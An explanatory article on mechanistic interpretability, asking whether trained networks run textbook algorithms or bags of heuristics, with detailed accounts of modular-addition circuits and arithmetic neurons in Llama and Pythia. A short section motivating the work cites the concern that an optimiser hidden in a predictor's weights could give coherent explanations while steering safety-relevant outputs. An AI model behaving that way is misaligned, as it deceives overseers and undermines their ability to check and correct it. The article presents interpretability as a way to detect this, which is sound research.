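# Neural networks that approximate textbook algorithms with a bag of heuristics

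## Algorithms, heuristics and how researchers tell them apart inside a network

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the training examples. People choose the examples and the adjustment rule, but not the procedure the trained network ends up following, which may or may not resemble a textbook algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify that procedure by working out how each component of a trained network contributes to its output. In arithmetic, board games, search and probabilistic inference, they have often found networks that reach the right answer by adding up many narrow rules rather than following the single clean algorithm a textbook would give.

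Column addition is an algorithm. To add 226 and 68, it starts with the ones column, where 6 and 8 make 14, so the 4 is written down and the 1 is carried. In the tens column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 make 9. The 2 in the hundreds column stays the same, giving 294. Each later step depends on the one before it, and the same steps work for numbers of any length.

A machine without such a procedure could add 226 and 68 using three rules that give points to candidate answers. The first uses the rough size of the two numbers and gives a point to everything between 280 and 310. The second uses their last digits and gives a point to everything that ends in 4. Those two rules leave 284, 294 and 304 tied. The third uses remainders on division by 3. Since 226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2, the sum must be a multiple of 3, so this rule gives a point to every multiple of 3. Only 294 gets three points, so the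 machine outputs it, although no rule computed the sum. Removing any one rule would leave several candidates tied.

A heuristic here is a narrow rule inside a network that activates on some inputs and pushes the output towards answers that are often, but not always, right. A bag of heuristics is many such rules whose contributions add up, with no single procedure coordinating them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues used the phrase in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) to describe how language models do arithmetic. They found individual neurons that behave like rules based on ranges, remainders or digit patterns. Real rules miss some cases they should cover and contribute uneven amounts in the cases they do cover.

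The distinction between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics is less sharp than the example suggests. Column addition itself relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and a bag with enough rules could be right on every input up to some size. But the algorithm has an organisation that the bag lacks. It follows a fixed order of steps and produces intermediate results, such as the carried 1, that later steps depend on, and researchers can look for both inside a network.

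### What a transformer adds up

Most of the networks that researchers have taken apart are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers (in the language model Llama3-8B, whole numbers up to about 1,000 are single tokens), and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. A layer doesn't overwrite the vector it receives; it adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as an identity, which in words comes to:

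state after layer n = input vector + everything that the attention heads and neurons of layers 1 to n have added

The identity leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which for any given input roughly amounts to reweighting the contributions.

Attention heads move information between positions. To answer "226 + 68 =", the network must produce the sum at the last token, the equals sign, whose vector initially contains no information about 226 or 68. A head computes a weight for each earlier position and adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the current one. This is how information about the two numbers reaches the equals sign.

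Neurons sit in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and work on one position at a time. Each neuron compares the current vector with a pattern stored in its input weights, producing a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. A neuron therefore works like an if-then rule, adding its vector when the pattern is present. One neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. Few neurons have such a clear role. As Barez and colleagues point out, many respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader, which is one reason interpreting a network neuron by neuron is slow.

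After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable next one. Because the final vector is a sum, and the conversion into logits is linear apart from the rescaling, researchers can calculate how much each component contributed directly to the logit of "294". The points in the three-rule machine are therefore much like the contributions to logits in a real network, where many components each raise some logits a little and lower others.

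This additive design may also make heuristics easy to learn, because a new rule can add its output to the same sum as the others without having to fit into a sequence of steps. This is a plausible reason to expect bags of heuristics, but it doesn't prove that training will favor them.

### Reading the network's state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a finished network, without changing the network, to predict some property of the input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool and found that categories became easier to separate with each deeper layer. Researchers who suspect that a network adds column by column could train a probe to predict whether a column carries a 1. They would train the probe on one set of sums and test it on another, so that it can't pass by memorising.

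A successful probe shows little more than that the carry can be decoded from the network's state. A powerful enough classifier could compute the carry itself from the digits 6 and 8, which the state certainly encodes. Restricting probes to linear classifiers limits this, but leaves the deeper problem that a network can contain information it doesn't use. In his review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) warns that what can be concluded from a good probe score is less obvious than people tend to assume. Barez and colleagues classify probing as non-mechanistic unless an intervention supports its findings.

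### Changing the network's state

In activation swapping, which most papers call activation patching, researchers replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and observe the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. A researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The researcher repeats this for every component.

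The choice of the second prompt determines which components the experiment can detect. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, for example, would locate the components that register the language. The experiment misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, however important it is. For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues took prompts such as 226 − 68 and swapped in activations from unrelated ones such as 21 + 17. They measured a component's importance by averaging the relative increase in the probability of 38, the answer to the second prompt, and the relative decrease in the probability of 158, the answer to the first.

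The direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from a run with the wrong answer into a run with the right one shows which components are necessary for the right answer. Copying the other way shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two hypothetical circuits. If the output requires both A and B, restoring only one doesn't recover the right answer, but breaking either one loses it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, and breaking only one has no effect.

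A bag of heuristics is much like the second circuit. When one rule fails, others still support the right answer, so losing a single rule may only narrow that answer's margin over the alternatives. But disturbing a component with no role in the task would also have a small effect. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to disturb many components together.

Ablation, a blunter intervention, switches a component off or fixes it at its average value to see what the network loses. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average to zero, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. They generally recommend swapping over both, because an ablated network can land in states that no real input would produce. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because in some networks a normally idle backup takes over when the main component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier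 measurement in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost boost to the logits, so the measured effect of the ablation was only about 0.3 of the main component's original contribution.

The two accounts of 226 + 68 predict different results when researchers use these tools. If the network adds by columns, some part of it holds the carried 1. Replacing that part's activity with its activity from a sum with no carry should turn 294 into 284, because the tens column now adds up to 8. The same swap should lower the answer by ten for any other sum that carries from the units column. If the network uses a bag of heuristics, no single swap will do this as consistently. Instead, ablating the neurons that favour answers between 280 and 310 should reduce accuracy on sums with answers in that range and leave most others unaffected. Nikankin and colleagues ran a test of this second kind. They switched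 off all the neurons of one heuristic type and compared the effect on prompts that the heuristic covers with the effect on prompts that it doesn't.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. Having proposed one, researchers need to know how much of the network's performance it accounts for, so they ablate everything outside it and measure what survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

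F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

Here c is the circuit, M is the whole network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every component ablated. NL is the normalised logit. To compute NL(c), researchers fix each component outside c at its average activation over all the arithmetic prompts, run the network on a prompt, and divide the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. When the intact network gets a prompt right, the correct answer has the highest logit, so NL(M) equals 1.

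Subtracting NL(∅) removes the part of the score that the averages produce on their own. If the fully ablated network scores 0.4 and the circuit alone scores 0.94, the faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9. Faithfulness is 0 for a circuit that does no better than the averages and 1 for one that matches the full network.

The faithfulness figure is easy to over-interpret. Nikankin and colleagues use the normalised logit as a stand-in for accuracy, but it can be high even when the answer is wrong. The score is 0.94, for instance, when the correct answer has a logit of 18.8 and a wrong answer has 20. In the earlier example, a circuit with this score would be 0.9 faithful and still get the sum wrong. Faithfulness also means little without the circuit's size, since the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit for itself. And they built and scored their circuit on prompts that the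 model had answered correctly, so the figure doesn't measure how well the circuit accounts for the model's mistakes.

Faithfulness identifies which parts of a network matter but not what those parts do, so it can't by itself distinguish an algorithm from a set of heuristics. A circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.95 could be running column addition or a thousand range rules. The residue, the part of a network's computation that an explanation does not account for, is usually larger than one minus the faithfulness because it includes both the components outside the circuit and any computation inside it that nobody has described.

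### Message passing

Column addition is the textbook algorithm for sums. For probabilistic inference, which means working out how likely various things are given some evidence, one textbook algorithm is message passing, in which each variable repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of the information it has so far.

Suppose overnight snow can delay the morning train, and a late train can delay a colleague who rides it. Snow affects the colleague's arrival in no other way. It snows on one night in five. The train is late 70 per cent of the time after snow and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The colleague is late 80 per cent of the time when the train is late and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. One morning the colleague arrives late, and nothing else is observed.

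The first message, from the colleague to the train, is that this observation is eight times as likely if the train was late as if it was on time. The algorithm combines this with the link between trains and snow and passes a new message to snow, that the evidence from this side is about three and a half times as likely if it snowed as if it didn't. Combined with the one-in-five starting chance of snow, this makes the probability of snow about 46 per cent. A message also travels from snow to the train. The weather alone makes a late train 22 per cent likely, and the colleague's message raises that to about 69 per cent. The 46 and 69 per cent figures are marginals. A marginal is the probability distribution of one variable given all the evidence.

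The colleague's lateness reaches the snow variable only through the train's summary. That summary leaves out whatever the snow variable sent to the train, because otherwise snow's prior probability would be counted again as new evidence. Belief propagation, the standard message-passing algorithm, follows this rule and gives exact answers as long as the links form a tree, a structure without loops. Where there are loops, evidence can travel around them and be counted more than once, so the answers become approximate.

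A trained network might land near 46 per cent without running the algorithm. It could instead combine rules, such as one that raises the chance of snow whenever somebody is late and another that lowers it when lateness is common anyway. It might also do something in between, passing recognisable messages but adding a patch in certain configurations. A patch is a small local correction that the algorithm does not call for. To find out which it does, researchers can use the same tools as before. They can probe the network's state for the message at the train, swap in that state from a morning when the colleague was on time, and check whether the estimate for snow falls by the amount the algorithm specifies.

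### Why goals come into it

Some researchers want to build AI that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that suitable training makes dangerous predictors rare. It identifies one remaining concern, which is that an optimiser in the weights could produce coherent explanations while steering the outputs that matter for safety.

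A network's behaviour alone may not reveal whether it has goals, which is a reason to look inside. If researchers found that a known inference algorithm accounted for what a predictor computes, they would have positive evidence that it does nothing else. That evidence is weaker for a bag of heuristics, because researchers have no single known procedure to check the whole network against. If a network turns out to be mostly message passing, with heuristic patches and some computation left unexplained, it is unclear whether they could still say it has no goals.

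## Modular addition: a small network that learned a nearly clean algorithm

The clearest case of a clean algorithm inside a trained network comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). They then worked out from its weights how it did this.

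The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It read three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign. Each number was a separate symbol, so before training nothing marked 37 as closer to 38 than to 90. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. There were few enough sums to check the finished network on every one, which nobody can do for a language model.

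### Adding angles

Addition modulo 113 can be done by adding angles, because a full turn around a circle returns to the same point. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around it, they sit about 3.19 degrees apart, with 100 at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. These two angles add up to 477.9 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 117.9, the angle of 37.

The numbers don't have to go round in their usual order. If each number sits 14 places further round than the one before it, all 113 still get places of their own, because 113 is prime, but the neighbours of 37 are now 29 and 45. The 14 is the circle's frequency, k. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own circle. Writing w for 2πk/113, it runs through these steps for each one:

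1. The embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. These are the coordinates of the two points on the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the coordinates of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
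3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so they can be stored in the weights.
4. The network adds the results for the five frequencies, each with its own weight α:

logit of c ≈ sum over k of α(k) · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

Step 2 is the hard one because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and the residual stream only adds. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it moves by a weight that also depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads doing this, each for a single frequency. The other two heads made the embeddings larger.

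### Why the network needs several frequencies

The cosine in step 4 equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other candidate, so in principle one frequency is enough to pick the right answer. But on each circle a wrong candidate sits one place away from the right one and scores cos(2π/113), about 0.9985, so the right answer leads by about 0.0015.

A network could increase that lead by multiplying the whole wave by a large number. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable answer, it needs a lead of 4.6 in the logits, so it would have to multiply the wave by about 3,000. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero and so discourages such large multipliers.

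Adding frequencies is more efficient, because candidates that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. The table lists each candidate's score by its distance from the right answer, with all five waves weighted equally (the trained network weights them somewhat unequally).

| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
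| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.340 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the right answer, and they score 2.41 lower. A multiplier of about 2 is now enough, where 3,000 was needed before.

Each wave on its own is a bit like a rule in a bag of heuristics, in that it favours several wrong answers almost as much as the right one. The network is cleaner than a bag of heuristics because one formula describes all five waves, with a different k for each, and holds for every input.

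### Checking the formula against the network

Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the weights that map the 512 neurons to the 113 logits from only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error below 0.55 per cent of the weights' size. They then measured the neurons' activity along those directions and found the products from step 2. For the cosine at frequency 14, the result was 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity requires equal coefficients, so the network follows it closely but not exactly.

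Ablation gave stronger evidence. The researchers measured loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the right answers. The intact network's loss was about 0.00000024. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised it sharply, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. When the researchers blocked only the ten directions in the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. So the network gets the right answers through the part that the formula describes, and the leftover parts slightly hurt its performance.

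Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned the same formula, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of product terms in an image generator that draws the answer when given pictures of the two numbers. Language models also have trigonometric features for ordinary arithmetic.

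### Grokking

The network first memorised the training sums, soon getting all of them right while failing on the test sums. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Using the formula, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the key frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised and made no use of those frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 the trigonometric circuit grew, although the test loss hardly moved. The jump came only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been masking the circuit's effect. The networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. When they were trained on 60 per cent or more of the sums, they generalised straight away.

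He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also divide grokking into three stages, though theirs are one of memorisation and two of generalisation. In their account, the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network ends up with. Each neuron initially contains all the frequencies, and the one that starts out strong and well aligned between the neuron's input and output grows exponentially faster than the others.

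### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the angle-adding algorithm the clock. They trained similar transformers on addition mod 59, fixing the attention in some of them so that every head gave both numbers the same weight. Such a head can't multiply and can only add the two points on the circle, which amounts to finding their midpoint.

The midpoint is enough to determine the answer. On an ordinary clock face, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both equal 6, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The sum of 8 and 10 is also 6 on a 12-hour clock, and their midpoint lies on the same line, on the far side of the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, with a thin slice of the disc around it, and the network has to find which slice the midpoint falls in. It needs an absolute value to treat the two ends of a line alike. Its neurons use a function called ReLU,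 which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so adding the outputs of two neurons with opposite inputs gives the absolute value.

The logits of this pizza algorithm have an extra factor:

logit of c ≈ sum over k of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers sit opposite each other, so the algorithm fails for those pairs. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues cut a constant-attention network down to a single circle, it got only 32.8 per cent of sums right; with three circles it got 91.4 per cent right. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

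Zhong and colleagues' networks moved from pizza to clock as ordinary attention was given more influence, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that formed circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. The rest formed a third group, and some of these arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. But Nanda and colleagues found trigonometric solutions in every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised, so the training set-up may strongly affect how common the clean algorithm is.

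### What the neurons do

Both accounts describe what enters the neurons and what leaves them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, asked how the neurons get from one to the other in networks with constant attention. Nearly every neuron works at one main frequency and responds most to one direction φ on that circle, and its output weights peak at twice the angle. Adding up several hundred such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons the estimate would be exact:

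∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running over the full circle

The right-hand side is the wave that the algorithm needs. In the study's main network, the actual sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper bound on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input, but the bound was 48 to 70 per cent. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output.

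He and colleagues describe the same process as a majority vote among noisy neurons. In their network, which added mod 23, the neurons of each frequency spread their directions evenly around the circle, so that most of the unwanted terms cancel. The remaining terms form a "flawed indicator function", which singles out the right answer imperfectly. Their theory uses neurons that square their input, and multiplying out the square gives two extra peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at a + b. Given 3 + 5, such a network would score 8 highest but also raise the scores of 6 and 10. The answer is still right, but no textbook procedure for addition would produce those extra peaks. Even spacing isn't strictly necessary, since *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random directions also give the right sum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number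 of neurons grows.

Yip and colleagues also found that the pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variance in their network's logits, while the clock formula, which should have fitted poorly, explained 98 per cent. The cause was something the pizza algorithm doesn't include, a weaker second frequency in most neurons at twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which helps the right answer most when the two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle. The term compensates for the pizza algorithm, which can't distinguish the right answer from the others in that case. Zhong and colleagues had also seen circles at double frequency in their network, but these contributed little to the final answers.

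### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock, the pizza and their relatives are versions of one algorithm. The paper likens this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, a rule for recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The paper proposes that each frequency instead supplies an approximate remainder. A neuron of frequency 14 fires when the answer lies in a certain run of neighbours on its circle, such as 29, 37 and 45, which the paper calls an approximate coset. Other frequencies have other runs, and the right answer is the candidate that lies in all of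 them. The three-rule machine that added 226 and 68 worked in much the same way.

They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, six frequencies picked at random give the right answer a lead of more than 0.6 over every other answer at least 90 per cent of the time. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, accuracy held up, though later layers of transformers also needed product terms. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that fit it exactly.

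This is good evidence that the variants share a structure, but weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because the shared description is loose. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine how many neurons each frequency needs. They also don't know why a one-layer network without learned embeddings uses every available frequency, when adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces the number to a handful.

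Much the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined the inputs to the neurons in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks these inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints would, whereas in a true clock they would lie only on the rim. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". But Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the two mainly by their logits, the network's outputs, and a network could start with midpoints and still produce clock-like logits if something corrected them on the way. Yip and colleagues found that kind of correction, though only in networks with constant attention. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the multiplication in step 2 is the least certain part of the original account, and the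 formula for the logits still holds.

Explained variance alone can't always settle such disputes, because the wrong algorithm can also explain most of the variance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) built artificial clock and pizza outputs and found that the formula for either one explains 81 per cent of the variance in the other. Researchers therefore have to look at the inputs where the two disagree, such as numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

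### How much of the network the formula explains

For the original network, the sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the loss fell to about a fifth of its value, so the unexplained 5 per cent wasn't helping the network to answer.

The account of the network's inner workings is less complete. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had more than 85 per cent of their variance explained by terms of a single frequency. Replacing those 433 with their fitted versions raised the loss by only 3 per cent, but the test left the other 79 unchanged, and nobody had described what they did. The analysis also left out a direct path around the neurons. Fixing that path's output at its average left accuracy unchanged but tripled the loss, which was very low to begin with.

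The cosine formula also fit some other networks in the same study less well. One network, trained on 80 per cent of the sums, used just two key frequencies and got more than 99.95 per cent of its test sums right, but the formula explained only 64 per cent of the variance in its logits.

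## Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn some arithmetic while learning to predict the next token of ordinary text, which sometimes contains sums. Nikankin and colleagues studied how four models released between 2021 and 2024 do arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used the models as released, without training them further on sums.

Every prompt had the form "226 − 68 =", with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operators. Division ignored remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 counted as 11, and every answer had to be a single token. Llama3-8B gets 97 per cent of the additions and 84 per cent of the multiplications right. The older models are much less accurate. GPT-J gets 23 per cent of the additions right, and Pythia-6.9B gets 30 per cent of the additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions right. The researchers did most of the detailed work on Llama3-8B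 and repeated the main experiments on the other three models.

### Where the answer forms

Activation swapping showed that Llama3-8B handles a prompt in three stages. First, the MLP in the first layer adds facts about each number at that number's position. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers that end in 8.

A few attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign. Three of them are used for all four operators. One reads the first number, one the second and one the operator. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs about 20. When the researchers stopped earlier heads from moving anything into the positions these three read, performance didn't change. So each head delivers information about only one token, and the model hasn't yet combined 226 with 68.

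The MLPs in the second half of the network combine the inputs at the equals sign. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

The circuit made of these parts has an average faithfulness of 0.96 on fresh prompts, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. To find out what the parts compute, the researchers ranked individual neurons in each of the later MLPs by activation swapping. The top 200 per layer, about 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for any one operator were unique to it, so at the neuron level the researchers treated the circuit as four circuits, one per operator, each with 3,200 neurons spread over 16 layers.

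### The rules that raise 158

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each of these neurons for every pair of numbers, which gives a square map for each operator. A neuron that responds to results in a certain range appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds when the first number is even appears as stripes. The researchers also converted each neuron's output vector directly into logits to see which number tokens it raises. They defined five types of rule by hand from the maps.

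| Type of rule | What the neuron responds to | Example met by 226 − 68 = 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | The digits of a number or the result fit a template | The second number ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | None |
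| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | None |

The range rule in the table belongs to neuron 12,439 in layer 24. It is a direct heuristic, meaning it depends on both numbers and its output vector raises the matching answers, including 158. Neurons that depend on only one number usually work indirectly. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to the digit 8 in the second number of a subtraction, but the tokens it raises most include 369, 271 and 761, which are unrelated to the answer. Its output probably matters as an input to later layers.

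Each direct neuron adds a little to the logit of 158, much as in the three-rule machine. The range rule, for example, separates 158 from 258, which rules about the last two digits can't do.

Real neurons match these heuristics only roughly. One addition neuron, labelled by the researchers as favouring results ending in 64, does raise the score of 164 most, but 163, 363 and 63 are also among its top ten.

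To label neurons at scale, the researchers compared each neuron with each rule. If a rule covered k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active or, for direct heuristics, those on which it most raised the right answer. They gave the neuron the rule's label if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of those prompts. They labelled 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, many with more than one rule, and found no recognisable pattern in the rest.

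The 60 per cent threshold is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would already overlap with that rule by about 50 per cent. The researchers set the threshold by estimating false matches and misses by hand, because there were no correct labels to check against. The 91 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the case for the bag of heuristics depends mostly on the effects of switching the neurons off.

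### Switching the rules off

The first ablation test switched off one rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most rules, accuracy on the other prompts fell less.

Most answers are still correct after the 29-point drop in accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues say this is because some neurons don't activate on prompts that their rule should cover, and because several unrelated rules support each answer. One would expect such overlap in a bag of heuristics, but the inactive neurons also make the neurons' labels look less reliable.

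In the second test, the researchers listed the rules that a prompt such as 226 − 68 satisfies and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules, up to a fixed number per layer. In all four models, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that the prompt doesn't satisfy. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy near zero.

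This is good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for a given prompt, but the comparison group is weak. A neuron whose rule the prompt doesn't satisfy is probably almost inactive already, so setting it to zero changes little. The test also can't distinguish a bag of independent rules from an organised procedure that uses the same neurons, because switching off the neurons would break either one.

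### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B's arithmetic errors did not come from missing heuristics. The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 others, and found that the prompts it got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics on average.

They then summed all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer, and this total was higher for prompts the model got right. They concluded that errors come mainly from weak total support, either because neurons fire too little on a particular prompt or because their output vectors barely raise the logit of the right token. But the difference was small, and they measured support only for the correct answer. If the correct answer is 158 and it has its usual total, the model could still output 148 because that answer gets too much support.

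### The heuristics during training

Snapshots of Pythia from throughout its training are public, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the heuristics had replaced some earlier method. They examined snapshots from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The final heuristic neurons took on their roles gradually. At each training snapshot, the heuristic neurons that remained at the end of training made an average of 79 per cent of the total contribution from heuristic neurons, so the rules the model later dropped mattered less. Removing 25 matched neurons per layer reduced accuracy to near zero at every snapshot. The researchers found no sign of a competing mechanism that later faded.

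The small modular-addition network developed differently, since its trigonometric circuit replaced memorised answers. Pythia might still have used another method before step 23,000, a period the analysis doesn't cover. It is also poor at arithmetic even at the end of training, so a model like Llama3-8B may have learned arithmetic differently from Pythia.

Two of the study's limits apply to all the results above. People chose the rule types by looking at the maps, so the types reflect patterns that people find easy to see. All four models also receive a number such as 226 as one token, whereas column addition needs separate digits. A model that receives numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to column addition.

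### Symbols, word problems and code

A model's accuracy on a problem can depend on how the problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B 2,520 multiplications in three forms. The model answered 75 per cent correctly as bare symbols, 97 per cent as Python code and 65 per cent as word problems. They asked whether the model uses different neurons for each form.

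When neurons in three Llama models were ranked separately for each form, the three lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less as lower-ranked neurons were added. So the forms share a core of top-ranked neurons, and the lower-ranked ones are more specialised. In Llama-3-8B, the core had 733 to 803 neurons, depending on the operator.

When the researchers kept enough of the shared neurons in the later MLPs and removed the other neurons there, the model retained most of its performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division recovered more slowly as they kept more shared neurons. Removing only the shared neurons caused performance to collapse, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and all earlier layers intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only if the rest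 of the network supplies them with the right information.

The researchers then tried to correct the model's answers to problems that it solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one.

| Operator | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | More than 97 per cent, with about 50 neurons per layer |
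| Multiplication | 80 to 85 per cent |
| Division, from word problems | About 90 per cent |
| Division, from code | Variable, and lower when more neurons were copied |

Copying random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the different forms share a circuit, and that failures come from the wrong activity in it.

The repair doesn't establish why the model failed. The copied activations come from a run with the same two numbers and the right answer, and many of these neurons directly promote that answer, so copying them largely supplies the answer to the failed run. If an attention head had delivered the wrong number to the equals sign, the shared neurons would be in the wrong state, and the copy would also repair the output. The experiment does show that all three forms can produce their answers through the same neurons.

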